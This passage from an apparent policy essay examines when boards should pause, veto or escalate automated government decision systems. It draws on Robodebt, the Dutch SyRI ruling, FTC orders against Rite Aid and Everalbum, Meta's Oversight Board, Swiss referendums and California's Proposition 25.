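In the example above, the tribunal reverses 15 of 113 decisions, or 13%, although only 2% of all stops are wrong. The reversal rate is higher than the error rate because wrongly treated claimants are more likely to appeal. The same problem arose in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the competing reversal rates ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of decisions taken to a hearing.

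Suppose a software update raises the share of wrong stops to 6%, or 150 in a quarter. If people appeal at the same rates as before, they file 45 justified appeals and 94 unjustified ones, and the reversal rate rises to 32%. A rule that pauses the model when the reversal rate reaches 25% would catch this fault in about 97% of quarters, and would pause the model by chance in fewer than one in a thousand normal quarters.

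But the rule could stop working if the office introduced an automatic hold. If the extra months of payment tripled the rate of unjustified appeals, to 12%, the faulty quarter would have 282 of them. The tribunal would then reverse 45 of 327 decisions, or 14%, almost the same rate as in a normal quarter before the change.

Counting reversals per 1,000 payment stops avoids this, because unjustified appeals do not affect the count. The count is 6 in a normal quarter and 18 in the faulty one, so the board could set the trigger at 12. If 30% of wrongly treated claimants appeal, 12 reversals per 1,000 stops imply that 4% of stops are wrong. That is just above the 3.8% at which holding every stop becomes worthwhile with the flawed review.

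Either rule can miss a fault that affects people who rarely appeal. Suppose the 100 extra wrong stops all affect claimants who cannot read the office's letters, and only three of them appeal. The tribunal then reverses 18 decisions, which is 16% of appeals and about 7 per 1,000 stops. Neither rule triggers a pause, even though errors have tripled. The board therefore still needs the random sample of files described earlier, which it can also use to estimate what share of wrongly treated people appeal.

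The office can distort the count of reversals by restoring a payment whenever a claimant looks likely to win, because the tribunal then never records a reversal. In 2026, GAO ruled for the protester in 43 cases, but agencies backed down in far more, which a count of rulings alone would miss. The board should count a conceded appeal as a reversal unless the office can show that it conceded for an unrelated reason, such as new evidence about the claimant.

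Appeals also arrive late. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a source at Australia's appeals tribunal who expected debts from the Robodebt scheme to take at least six to eight months to reach it. At the scheme's early pace of 20,000 letters a week, the government could have sent about 520,000 letters in six months. When new appeals rise suddenly, the board should therefore check a sample straight away but not yet pause the model, since a campaign group can also cause a rise.

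### Robodebt: hundreds of rulings and no pause

Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment when the two did not match. If a person did not explain the difference, the system spread her annual pay evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the system would count A$13,000 as unreported income.

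Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The scheme went ahead anyway, according to the overview of the later Royal Commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It began with pilots in 2015 and moved fully online in September 2016. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the new system soon sent that many letters a week.

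On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful (the responsible minister gives this date in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). He ruled the same way four more times that year. The government corrected the individual debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging other people's income.

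It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier. A government appeal would have taken the question to the second tier, which did publish its decisions, but the government never appealed against Carney's rulings. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal rejected debts calculated by averaging, though the minister gave the number as 424, and 114 in which it accepted them. The Commission found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those 114 cases.

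Carney (2026) calculates in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only about one in 2,000 of the 794,000 wrong debts reached outside review. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department sometimes avoided making the formal decision that would have let them go further. The debt notices also did not explain how the debts were calculated, so many people could not have known what to contest.

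A rule based on the reversal rate in appeals would have triggered a pause here, because the rate was 79% (431 of 545). The count per 1,000 decisions would have stayed far below the trigger of 12 suggested for the benefits office, since even if all 431 cases concerned Robodebt debts, they amount to about 0.5 per 1,000. A board should therefore use both measures, and let the percentage trigger a pause once the tribunal has decided a minimum number of cases, such as 30.

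Carney's first ruling also deserved a response, without waiting for 30 cases. Unlike a ruling that a claimant's wages were wrong, a ruling that the method is unlawful concerns everyone subjected to it. The government was entitled to disagree, since one tribunal member can be mistaken. A sensible rule would give the office 28 days either to appeal against such a ruling or to suspend the method. Either choice would have made the problem public in 2017.

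In August 2018, draft advice from outside solicitors also found averaging unlawful, but the government neither finalised the advice nor acted on it. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. On 19 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Shortly afterwards, a second case, brought by a woman named Amato, led to a settlement and a court declaration against averaging.

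The Commission reports that the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The government had promised savings of A$1.7 billion in the original budget package. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Part of the failure was that nobody had the job of connecting the cases. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. Shared equally, that is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have read the decisions and passed on the important ones.

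The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends setting up a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials, and publishing first-tier decisions that matter for law or policy. It also recommends that the agency not pursue a debt while somebody disputes it, unless a law expressly allows the agency to do so. Such a hold has to apply to every program that acts on the debt. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes an account of a client with a brain injury whose file recorded that recovery was on hold during a review. She kept getting calls demanding money, and the agency eventually explained that a computer was making the calls and staff could not override it.

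Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that can refer a systemic problem to the responsible department. The department then has three months to report what it has done, but Carney notes that nothing guarantees a real correction. The first referral followed a 2024 ruling on how the department had assigned income to fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, although the council that received the referral declined to hold an inquiry.

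In another case, the employment department paused automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments after realising that the cancellations did not match the law. The tribunal had not detected or referred the problem.

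## Deciding when a binding veto is justified

If the benefits board argues for a veto after its ninety days of pauses run out, it has to show that the model should not run, which requires more than the suspicion that justified the first pause.

### Four grounds for a final refusal

A common reason given for a binding veto is that the harm cannot be undone. By itself, this is only a reason to pause the decision and learn more. It becomes a reason to veto the decision only when there is little left to learn and the chance of harm is still high.

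Suppose a reviewer has spent the full ninety days on one payment stop and still cannot tell whether it is correct. On the earlier figures, a wrong stop costs the claimant €10,000, and blocking a correct one for the seventeen months left on the claim costs the city €1,700. If there is a 10% chance that the stop is wrong, letting it go ahead costs €1,000 on average and a veto costs €1,530. At 20%, letting it go ahead costs €2,000 and a veto costs €1,360. The veto is justified only in the second case, although the claimant's loss would be equally permanent in both.

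The second ground is that the decision breaches a right, whatever its benefits. If the model used claimants' ethnicity to choose whose payments to stop, the board could veto the decision without estimating the harm. Robodebt was similar, because averaging people's income had no legal basis, however many real debts it found.

Many rights, however, allow some weighing against other interests. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records from several public bodies to identify people to investigate for benefit, tax or employment fraud. The Hague District Court ruled against it in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), based on the right to private life, which a state may restrict if it strikes a fair balance. The court accepted that fraud was a pressing problem, since nobody disputed the state's estimate that welfare fraud alone cost between half a billion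 and one billion euros. It also held that risk profiling does not in itself breach the right.

The SyRI law failed because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The law did not disclose the risk indicators, the type of algorithm or how officials had validated the model, and the state did not supply this information in court either. Officials did not notify people when the system flagged them. Because agencies had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, the court could not rule out the risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants. It therefore condemned the legislation "in its current form", which left room for a better law. A board that relies on this ground should likewise name the feature that breaches the right, so that the office knows what to change.

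The third ground for a binding veto is that the operator has failed to fix a fault. The case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows why an operator's record matters. The company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it. The company later switched to software that let staff report false matches, and it told staff to report them, but it did not make sure that they did.

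The FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on data security. The alleged violation bears on how far a regulator could trust the company's next promise, but it is not evidence that the company ignored a known fault in these cameras, because the order did not concern facial recognition. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, but settled, so they were never tested at trial.

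An unrepaired fault does not justify a veto on its own, because the fault may be harmless or the office may be waiting for a software change that only its supplier can make. The board should ask whether the fault would justify a veto if it continued, and whether the office had a realistic chance to repair it.

The fourth ground is that the same fault turns up in repeated pauses. Suppose the board starts out 80% sure that the office is competent, and that repairs work nine times in ten if it is and one time in ten if it isn't. The board should then expect the first repair to work with a probability of 74%. If that repair fails, the probability for the second falls to 35%, and if the second also fails, the probability for the third falls to 14%. Two failed repairs are therefore strong evidence against relying on a third.

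This calculation assumes that each pause provides independent evidence about the model. If the same reviewer applies the same mistaken test three times, the board has only one piece of evidence. Someone who took no part in the earlier reviews should confirm the fault before the board vetoes the model on this ground.

### The procedure that a pause can postpone

Overseers can call a pause before explaining it, because somebody must justify it soon afterwards. Anthropic had ninety minutes to withdraw its models in June 2026, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An emergency may justify skipping that process for a pause of a few days, but it cannot justify skipping it for a veto, because the board can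 keep the model paused while it follows the full procedure.

The board should first give the office notice of the alleged fault and the evidence at least four weeks before the vote. The four weeks fit within the ninety days if the board starts by the second month. The board should give the supplier the same notice, because the supplier may be the only party that can explain or repair the model.

The office can then challenge the evidence at a hearing. The board should also hear claimants, including any who would be worse off under a veto because the model approves their claims faster than clerks would.

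The people who decide should have no stake in the outcome. SyRI had a review body, but The Hague District Court noted that its advice was not binding and that its members represented agencies with an interest in finding fraud. One of those agencies, the labour inspectorate, also analysed the data that determined whom the system flagged.

A veto also needs more votes than a pause. The earlier voting calculation gave two or three votes out of nine for a pause, and four for a veto by a board that cannot pause. Four is too few if a simple majority can lift the veto, because the other five members could lift it at once. Requiring six votes to lift it would prevent this but would let four members keep the model off indefinitely. The simplest rule is to require five votes both to impose a veto and to lift it, counted against the full membership so that absences do not make a veto easier.

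The board should state in writing the ground for the veto, the evidence, the part of the system the veto covers, and what would persuade the board to lift it. Unless the office knows what would persuade the board, it cannot tell whether to repair the model or abandon it.

Finally, the office should be able to ask a court to overturn the veto. The rules should say whether the veto stays in force while the court decides. If an appeal automatically suspended the veto, as an objection suspends many official orders in Germany, the office could restart a dangerous model just by appealing. A better rule would keep the veto in force but let the court suspend it if the board's case looks weak.

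### What three final stops forbade

The SyRI ruling was narrower than many accounts suggest. The court declared that the two provisions authorising SyRI have no binding effect for four organisations and the people whose interests they represent. It did not order the government to stop the profiling immediately, although Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, reports that it did. The court left intact the separate provision that lets agencies exchange data, and it refused to order the government to destroy the data it had collected or disclose its risk models.

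The effect was still final, because the government did not appeal and an agency needs a legal basis to process people's records. But the lawsuit had taken almost two years, from March 2018 to February 2020, and the system remained legally available throughout. Privacy First says pressure from the case led Rotterdam and several other municipalities to stop using it in 2019, before the judges ruled.

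The FTC alleged that Everalbum's photo storage app, Ever, applied face recognition to most users' photos without letting them turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model it had developed with face data from the app's users. The company can still use face recognition, but it must obtain users' consent before using their faces for it.

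Deleting the models went further than a fine or a promise to behave better. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, who argued that companies should give up both unlawfully collected data and its benefits. Otherwise, a company could keep a valuable model and lose only photos it no longer needed.

The deletion's effect on Everalbum is less clear. The company closed the app in September 2020, months before the order became final, and renamed itself Paravision in 2021. It still sells face recognition to businesses and governments, and says it trained this technology on other images. The veto therefore removed particular models but did not end the business they belonged to.

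The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) imposes a broader ban on Rite Aid, forbidding it to use facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. The order also gave the company 45 days to delete its facial recognition images and any models built from them, and required it to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

The five-year ban ends automatically, so it is a very long pause under the definitions used here. But even after that, the order would have required Rite Aid to test any facial recognition system under realistic conditions, measure its error rates for different groups and set up a complaints procedure before using it. The company would also have had to stop using the system if it lacked reliable scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate, or if it could not remove a substantial risk to customers.

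| | What the stop covered | How long it lasts | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The legal basis for using the system | No end date | The judgment appoints no monitor |
| Everalbum | Models built from users' faces, and new uses without consent | Deletion is permanent; the order lasts at least 20 years | Sworn statements, a report after one year, ten years of records, and FTC inspections |
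| Rite Aid | Facial recognition in stores and online | Five years | A sworn statement of deletion and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |

Both FTC orders rely heavily on the company's own reports. Paravision told the FTC a year later that it had confirmed the deletions on time. A false sworn statement is a crime, which gives executives a reason to be careful, but an outsider would struggle to prove that no copy of a model survives. The FTC can demand records, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. These powers are better suited to finding a model in use than one in storage.

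A benefits board could more easily check that a veto was being followed. If the model is switched off, every payment stop should record the name of the clerk who decided it, and an auditor could ask a sample of clerks how they reached their decisions. Those interviews would also catch an office that had moved the same scoring formula into a spreadsheet.

Bloomberg Law's *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair*, written by practitioners, says that complying with these orders often costs a business tens of millions of dollars. It counts at least 21 actions that the FTC brought between January 2018 and May 2025 against parties already under its consumer protection orders, 17 of which began within ten years of the order. This suggests that most of the benefit of long supervision comes early. However, in 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid of breaking its 2010 order, which would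 have lapsed by then if it had lasted only ten years. Lighter checks in the second decade might be a reasonable compromise.

The two FTC cases also provide little evidence about whether bans work. WHYY reports that Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in July 2020, more than three years before the ban. The chain closed its last 89 stores in 2025, with more than three years of the ban left to run (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

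Deletion raises a further problem because nobody can reverse it if the veto was mistaken. If a court overturned a ban on the benefits model, the office could switch the model back on, but the court could not restore a deleted model. Everalbum and Rite Aid had both waived their right to challenge their orders, so this risk did not arise. A board that imposes deletion on an unwilling office should wait until the appeals are over and have someone independent keep a sealed copy in the meantime.

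### Rulings that bind and rulings that advise

A binding power can cover too little. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to review its decisions about users' posts. *The Oversight Board’s Dormant Power to Review Facebook’s Algorithms* explains that, under the Board's charter, Meta must promptly carry out a ruling to restore or remove a post but only has to consider the Board's advice on policy.

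Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a user who disagrees with a platform's decision take it to a dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. The user can still go to court.

In 2021, its first year of rulings, the Oversight Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. The European Commission reported that article 21 bodies overturned the platform in about half of the disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. As with the benefit appeals, neither figure is an estimate of how often the original decisions are wrong. The Board also picks its own cases, so its higher rate is not evidence that it is stricter.

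For a non-binding decision, the more useful figure is how often the platform complies. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the share of these decisions that they carry out. A low share would mean that many users win without getting their posts or accounts back.

Compliance with advice is harder to count. The Oversight Board issued an opinion on "cross-check", a Meta programme that gives certain users' posts extra review to avoid removing them by mistake. In its published responses to the first eleven recommendations, Meta labelled two "implementing fully", seven "implementing in part" and two "no further action".

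Some responses in the middle category are close to refusals. The Board advised Meta to require more than one employee to approve each addition to the list of protected users. Meta replied that this would divert staff from urgent work and offered audits and quality checks instead, but still labelled its response "implementing in part". Counting partial implementation as compliance would give a rate of nine in eleven, which overstates how much of the advice Meta took.

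The Board's most famous case shows another limit. Facebook suspended President Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that a restriction was justified but objected that the suspension had no fixed length and no standard for ending it. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate response. Facebook set a two-year suspension and said it would readmit Trump after that only if the serious risk to public safety had passed.

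The Board was right that a ban needs a standard for lifting it. But it returned the hardest question to Facebook, whose decision it was reviewing. It had asked whether Facebook's algorithms had amplified Trump's posts, and the company declined to answer. A body with a binding vote can still decide badly if the operator controls the evidence.

Critics also doubt that the Board's rulings bind Meta in any strong sense. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, points out that they have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. She adds that the Board tracks whether Meta adopts its recommendations but not whether doing so helps users. Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, argues that the Board's ties to Meta and its narrow jurisdiction weaken its legitimacy, and that state certification gives article 21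 bodies a stronger basis.

These criticisms have limits. A separate trust funds the Board, and Douek credits it with real independence and with reforms that campaigners had failed for years to win. A company may also obey a body it could abolish, since abolishing it would look bad. But that pressure could weaken if the company stopped caring about its reputation on the issue, and a benefits claimant should not have to depend on such pressure.

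It is better for a veto power to come from someone other than the operator. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this for a US government AI project, where Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. For the benefits board, the city council could pass a rule that the office cannot change. The rule should cover the model as well as individual cases. If the board could bind the office only case by case, it might issue hundreds of rulings against the method without ending its use, as Australia's tribunal did over Robodebt.

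### The case against vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), gives a general reason to use vetoes sparingly. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding one can never widen the range of changes that all veto players will accept, and usually narrows it.

Suppose the benefits model stops a payment when its score reaches 50. The office would prefer a level of 40, to catch more overpayments, and the council would prefer 20. Each will accept any level closer to its own preference than 50 is. The office accepts levels between 30 and 50, and the council accepts all of those too, so they can agree on anything in that range. The effect of giving the board a veto depends on what it wants:

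- If the board prefers 30, it accepts the whole range and nothing changes.
- If it prefers 45, only levels between 40 and 50 remain possible.
- If it prefers 60, no change can pass, because the others want to lower the level and the board wants to raise it.

Each added veto also blocks more sound changes by mistake. If five bodies can each veto a change, and each wrongly blocks 5% of sound changes independently of the others, together they block about 23%. A city should therefore count the existing powers to stop its model, described earlier, before adding another.

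Tsebelis's theory is neutral on whether blocking change is good or bad, since that depends on the status quo. A veto over a risky replacement protects claimants if the current payment system works, but if a harmful model is already running, a veto over every change could block the repair. The board's veto should therefore cover the use of the model, or of a named feature, but not changes that only reduce the number of wrongful stops.

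The Polish liberum veto is the classic warning about binding vetoes. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single member of the parliament of Poland-Lithuania could object to end its session and cancel everything it had already passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. Foreign powers that wanted to keep the country weak could bribe one member instead of persuading a majority. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

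Poland's powerful neighbours and deep internal divisions also contributed to this. But the veto was dangerous because one person could use it without giving a reason, nobody could overturn it, and it destroyed decisions unrelated to the objection. A benefits veto that needs five votes and written reasons, covers one system and is open to appeal avoids all these faults.

Poles also got around the veto by forming confederations, political leagues whose assemblies decided by majority. An office facing an unreasonable veto might similarly relaunch the model as a "pilot" or buy the same service from a contractor. The veto should therefore apply to what the system does, whatever the office calls it. But if officials keep looking for ways around their board, the board should consider whether it is blocking too much.

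### The case against having only pauses

A board that can only pause a model gives the operator a reason to wait. Suppose a faulty model would cost €600,000 to repair and will be worth €2.4 million to the city over the rest of its life. If the board can pause it for at most ninety days, the operator can do nothing and switch it back on unrepaired when the pause ends. Repairing it would bring no financial gain.

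The possibility of a veto changes this, because an office that expects a veto unless it repairs the model risks the whole €2.4 million by waiting. Repair becomes cheaper than waiting once the office thinks the chance of a veto is above 25%, assuming the repair would work and the board would accept it. The power can therefore be useful even if the board rarely exercises it, but only if the office believes it might.

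If the board keeps renewing its pauses instead of issuing a binding veto, the result is a veto without the hearing and larger majority that should come with one, as the earlier examples of pauses that became vetoes showed. Fines and bad publicity sometimes make an operator repair its system, but a fine has to exceed what the operator saves by leaving the fault alone, and the people whom the model harms go on losing money in the meantime.

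The best argument for a pause-only board is that the operator may be right to wait. If the office has examined the alleged fault in good faith and found nothing, it can sensibly let the pause expire, and a veto could force it to spend €600,000 on an unnecessary repair. This is a reason to let the office request an early hearing to present its evidence, but the argument does not apply to an office that accepts the fault exists and prefers not to pay for the repair.

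Whether waiting should be enough to overcome an objection also depends on who is waiting. The House of Commons can wait out a delay by the House of Lords because voters elected the Commons and not the Lords. An elected council that has heard the board's objections might reasonably claim the same right over its benefits model, but the manager who runs the software has no such claim.

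## Deciding when a court, a legislature or the voters should settle it

A board can pause or veto the benefits model and still face a dispute that it should not settle. Mushkani's *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* would let any resident ask for a hold on a city's algorithms, but it names no higher body to take over if people still disagree when the civic board's thirty-day hold ends. Mushkani describes the thresholds for a hold as value judgements that each city should make through public deliberation, which implies that part of the dispute should be settled outside the board.

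### Who should answer which question

Suppose reviewers report that the model wrongly stops 3% of payments to people with irregular wages and 1% of payments to everyone else. Board members could disagree about whether these figures are right, whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, or whether the city should run such a model even if it is lawful.

Experts should check the figures. They can reread a sample of files, and no vote would change the error rate they find. But some of their choices only look technical. If they count a stop as wrong only when the claimant went unpaid for more than a month, the 3% error rate might fall to 1%. They may also depend on the office or the supplier for their fees. A board can reduce both problems by choosing the experts itself and having them publish the rate under several definitions. Someone else should then decide how high a rate is acceptable.

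Discrimination is a question for a court, which has to hear both sides and give reasons. Its ruling binds the office even if most residents like the model. The Hague court, for example, ruled against the SyRI legislation even though the Dutch parliament had passed it. But judges usually wait for somebody to sue, and they can't raise the money that compliance may require. They are also poorly placed to decide whether a lawful system is worth having.

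That last question can remain open even when everyone agrees on the facts. On the earlier figures, 98 of every 100 payment stops are sound and save the city €2,000 each, or €196,000. The other two cost claimants €10,000 each, or €20,000. The savings are almost ten times the losses, but they go to people other than those who bear the losses. No expert can work out whether two households should risk their homes to save everyone else money. An elected council can weigh this trade-off, spend some of the savings on compensation, and change its mind later.

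The council may be no more neutral than the office, because it also spends the savings. Legislatures can also fail to act. By mid-October 2026, for example, Congress had not acted on its AI bills. A popular vote can bypass elected politicians who have a stake in the answer or keep avoiding the question, but it suits far fewer questions than a council vote.

### Why voters should not decide cases

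In March 2000, voters in Emmen, a Swiss town near Lucerne, voted by secret ballot on which foreign residents could become citizens. They accepted the Italian applicants and rejected the rest, most of whom came from the former Yugoslavia. In 2003, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that such ballots were unconstitutional, partly because rejected applicants are entitled to reasons, which a secret ballot cannot provide.

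The political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied about 1,400 Swiss municipalities and found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians took over decisions on citizenship applications from voters. The rise was largest for the most marginalised groups. Unlike voters, politicians had to justify a refusal and could expect a court to check it.

A vote on one claimant's payments would have the same faults and would also expose her wage slips and medical notes to the whole city. The model stops about 830 payments a month, so voters could decide only a handful of them. Reviewers, tribunals and courts should decide these cases.

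General questions about minority rights are harder to assign. Voters have sometimes extended such rights, and a right that a majority has endorsed may be harder to repeal. But people vote differently when they expect the harm to fall on somebody else. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State’s Bail System?* (2026) reports that Alabama and Indiana scheduled votes in 2026 on letting judges hold more people in jail before trial. Few people voting on such a measure expect to be arrested. A sensible compromise is to let voters add protections for a minority but have the courts enforce a minimum that no local vote can remove.

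### Holds that pass the question to someone else

Some constitutions and treaties provide for putting a law on hold and referring it to a body that can settle the matter. A city could adapt this arrangement for software.

EUR-Lex's *Flexibility in EU decision-making* explains that no single country can veto a draft law under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Governments were reluctant to accept this for criminal justice, so Article 82(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives each of them an emergency brake. A member state that considers that a draft directive on criminal procedure would affect fundamental aspects of its justice system can send the draft to the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet. This suspends the procedure. If the leaders reach a consensus, they return the draft within four months and the procedure resumes, according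 to the European Parliament's *An area of freedom, security and justice*.

The draft does not automatically revive when the four months end. Without an agreement, legislators shelve it or the Commission proposes a new one, according to EUR-Lex. Since a consensus has to include the country that objected, that country can keep the draft from ever binding it. But it cannot stop nine or more other countries from going ahead with the draft among themselves, which makes the brake less useful as a bargaining threat. A city could do the same by letting one borough opt out of the benefits model without stopping the others from using it.

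Switzerland lets voters block new federal laws. Under Article 141 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation*, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can demand a popular vote on one within 100 days of its publication. The law ordinarily cannot take effect until that period has passed. It can then take effect without a vote unless objectors have demanded one.

A rejection by voters can lead to a better system if their objection is specific. In 2021, about 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identities, after a campaign that focused on the plan to let private companies issue them. Parliament then passed a version in which the state would issue them, and voters narrowly approved it in 2025.

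Urgent laws follow a different rule. Article 165 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* lets parliament bring one into force immediately, for a limited time, if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. If the law is meant to last more than a year, opponents can still demand a vote. It then stays in force while they campaign, but lapses one year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament cannot renew an urgent law that failed to win approval, which closes the loophole that allowed the second US drilling moratorium. Parliament passed the Swiss Covid-19 Act in September 2020, and voters approved it the following June, about three months before it would have lapsed.

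| | Who triggers it | What is on hold | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU emergency brake | One member state | A draft law | The draft stays blocked, but nine states can adopt it among themselves |
| Swiss optional referendum | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | A law that is not yet in force | Without a petition, the law can take effect |
| Swiss urgent law | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | Nothing, because the law already applies | A challenged law lapses after a year |

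All of these are slow compared with a ninety-day pause. The *Federal Act on Political Rights* requires the Swiss government to decide what goes to a vote at least four months before the vote, though the government can shorten this for urgent laws. An ordinary challenge that uses its full 100 days therefore takes more than seven months. The benefits board could not keep the model paused for that long without the evidence needed for a veto, so the urgent-law design suits the board better. The model would run while people argued about it, and its supporters would have to win approval within a year.

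### California's vote on risk scores

California's Proposition 25 was a statewide vote on whether risk scores should replace money in deciding who leaves jail before trial. People who are arrested can often get out by paying bail, which they get back if they appear in court. *Proposition 25* (2020), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, lists bail in Los Angeles County at the time as $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for burning down a home. People without that much money can pay a bail agent a non-refundable fee, typically up to 10% of the bail, or stay in jail.

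In August 2018, the state legislature passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have abolished money bail. Jails would have released most people accused of misdemeanours within 12 hours. Staff would have assessed most others with a tool that adds up points for traits linked to missing court or committing a new crime. One such tool gives extra points to people under 22. Staff would generally have had to release low-risk people without asking a judge, and could not have released high-risk people before their first court hearing. Each court would have made its own rules for medium-risk people. The score would often have determined whether someone was released in the first day or two, after which a judge would have decided.

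A lawyer filed a petition against SB 10 the day after the governor signed it, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)*. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association, organised the campaign, which needed 365,880 valid signatures within 90 days of the signing. It submitted 576,822, at a cost of about $2.8 million. In January 2019, state officials confirmed that enough signatures were valid. This put the law, which was due to take effect in October 2019, on hold until the November 2020 election.

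The hold alone was worth far more to the bail industry than the petition cost. Bail agents and insurers collected about $560 million in fees in 2018, so at that rate a thirteen-month delay protected about $600 million. The figure was probably lower, because California experimented with "zero bail" during the pandemic. Still, the industry would have recovered the cost of the petition if it kept even half a cent of each dollar as profit. Robert Hertzberg, the senator who sponsored SB 10, complained that companies could make money for a year by delaying the law.

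The committee supporting the law raised $15.3 million, including $5 million from the philanthropist John Arnold and $6 million from the former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie, while the opposing committees raised $11.3 million, mostly from bail companies and their insurers. The opposition also included people who wanted to abolish cash bail. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California on the same side as the bail industry and more than two dozen sheriffs.

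Part of the argument was factual. Human Rights Watch (2020) called the tools racially biased and expected the law to put more people in jail before trial. California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* (2020) forecast fewer people in jail before their first hearing. Both forecasts could have been right, because judges might have used their new powers to detain more people at later hearings. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the jail population to fall overall but warned that some people who would have paid bail might be held until trial. Voters had to choose between these forecasts before anyone had tried the law.

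Californians rejected the measure by 9.4 million votes to 7.2 million, or 56.4% to 43.6%. Someone could have voted no to keep cash bail, to keep suspects in jail or to stop computers from scoring people. Opponents did campaign against algorithms, and the president of the state's NAACP, a civil rights group, warned that computer models discriminate against minorities. But the ballot title and summary did not mention software. The summary described a system "based on a determination of public safety and flight risk". The result is therefore weak evidence about what Californians think of algorithmic decisions.

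### What happened to the tools after the vote

California courts kept using risk assessment tools after voters rejected SB 10. Researchers at PPIC, a California policy institute, had found that 49 of the state's 58 counties used such tools alongside bail. In 2019, while SB 10 was on hold, the legislature gave the courts $75 million for pilot programmes that required the tools. Ten days after the vote, the state courts' policymaking body received recommendations on how to use them.

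All 58 county courts now use a risk assessment tool, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Staff produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025, not counting Los Angeles. Each risk report goes to a judge, who considers the score alongside other information, so the score has less formal power than SB 10 would have given it. A 2019 law, SB 36, requires agencies to validate their tools and publish information about them, according to the Judicial Council.

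The pilots supplied some of the evidence that voters had lacked. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates* summarised the results in July 2023, nearly three years after the vote. The programmes increased releases by 5.7% for people accused of misdemeanours and 8.8% for those accused of felonies, and reduced the likelihood of rearrest by 5.8% and 2.4% respectively. Missed court dates fell by 6.8% in misdemeanour cases but rose by 2.5% in felony cases. The Council was reporting on its own programme. The pilot courts also offered help such as transport vouchers and, in many cases, reminders of court dates, so the results don't measure how much the scores contributed.

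The ballot asked only about SB 10, so officials did not defy the voters. But anyone who voted no to get rid of the scores was left with both the scores and cash bail. A ballot on an automated system should therefore state what will happen to the software under either result.

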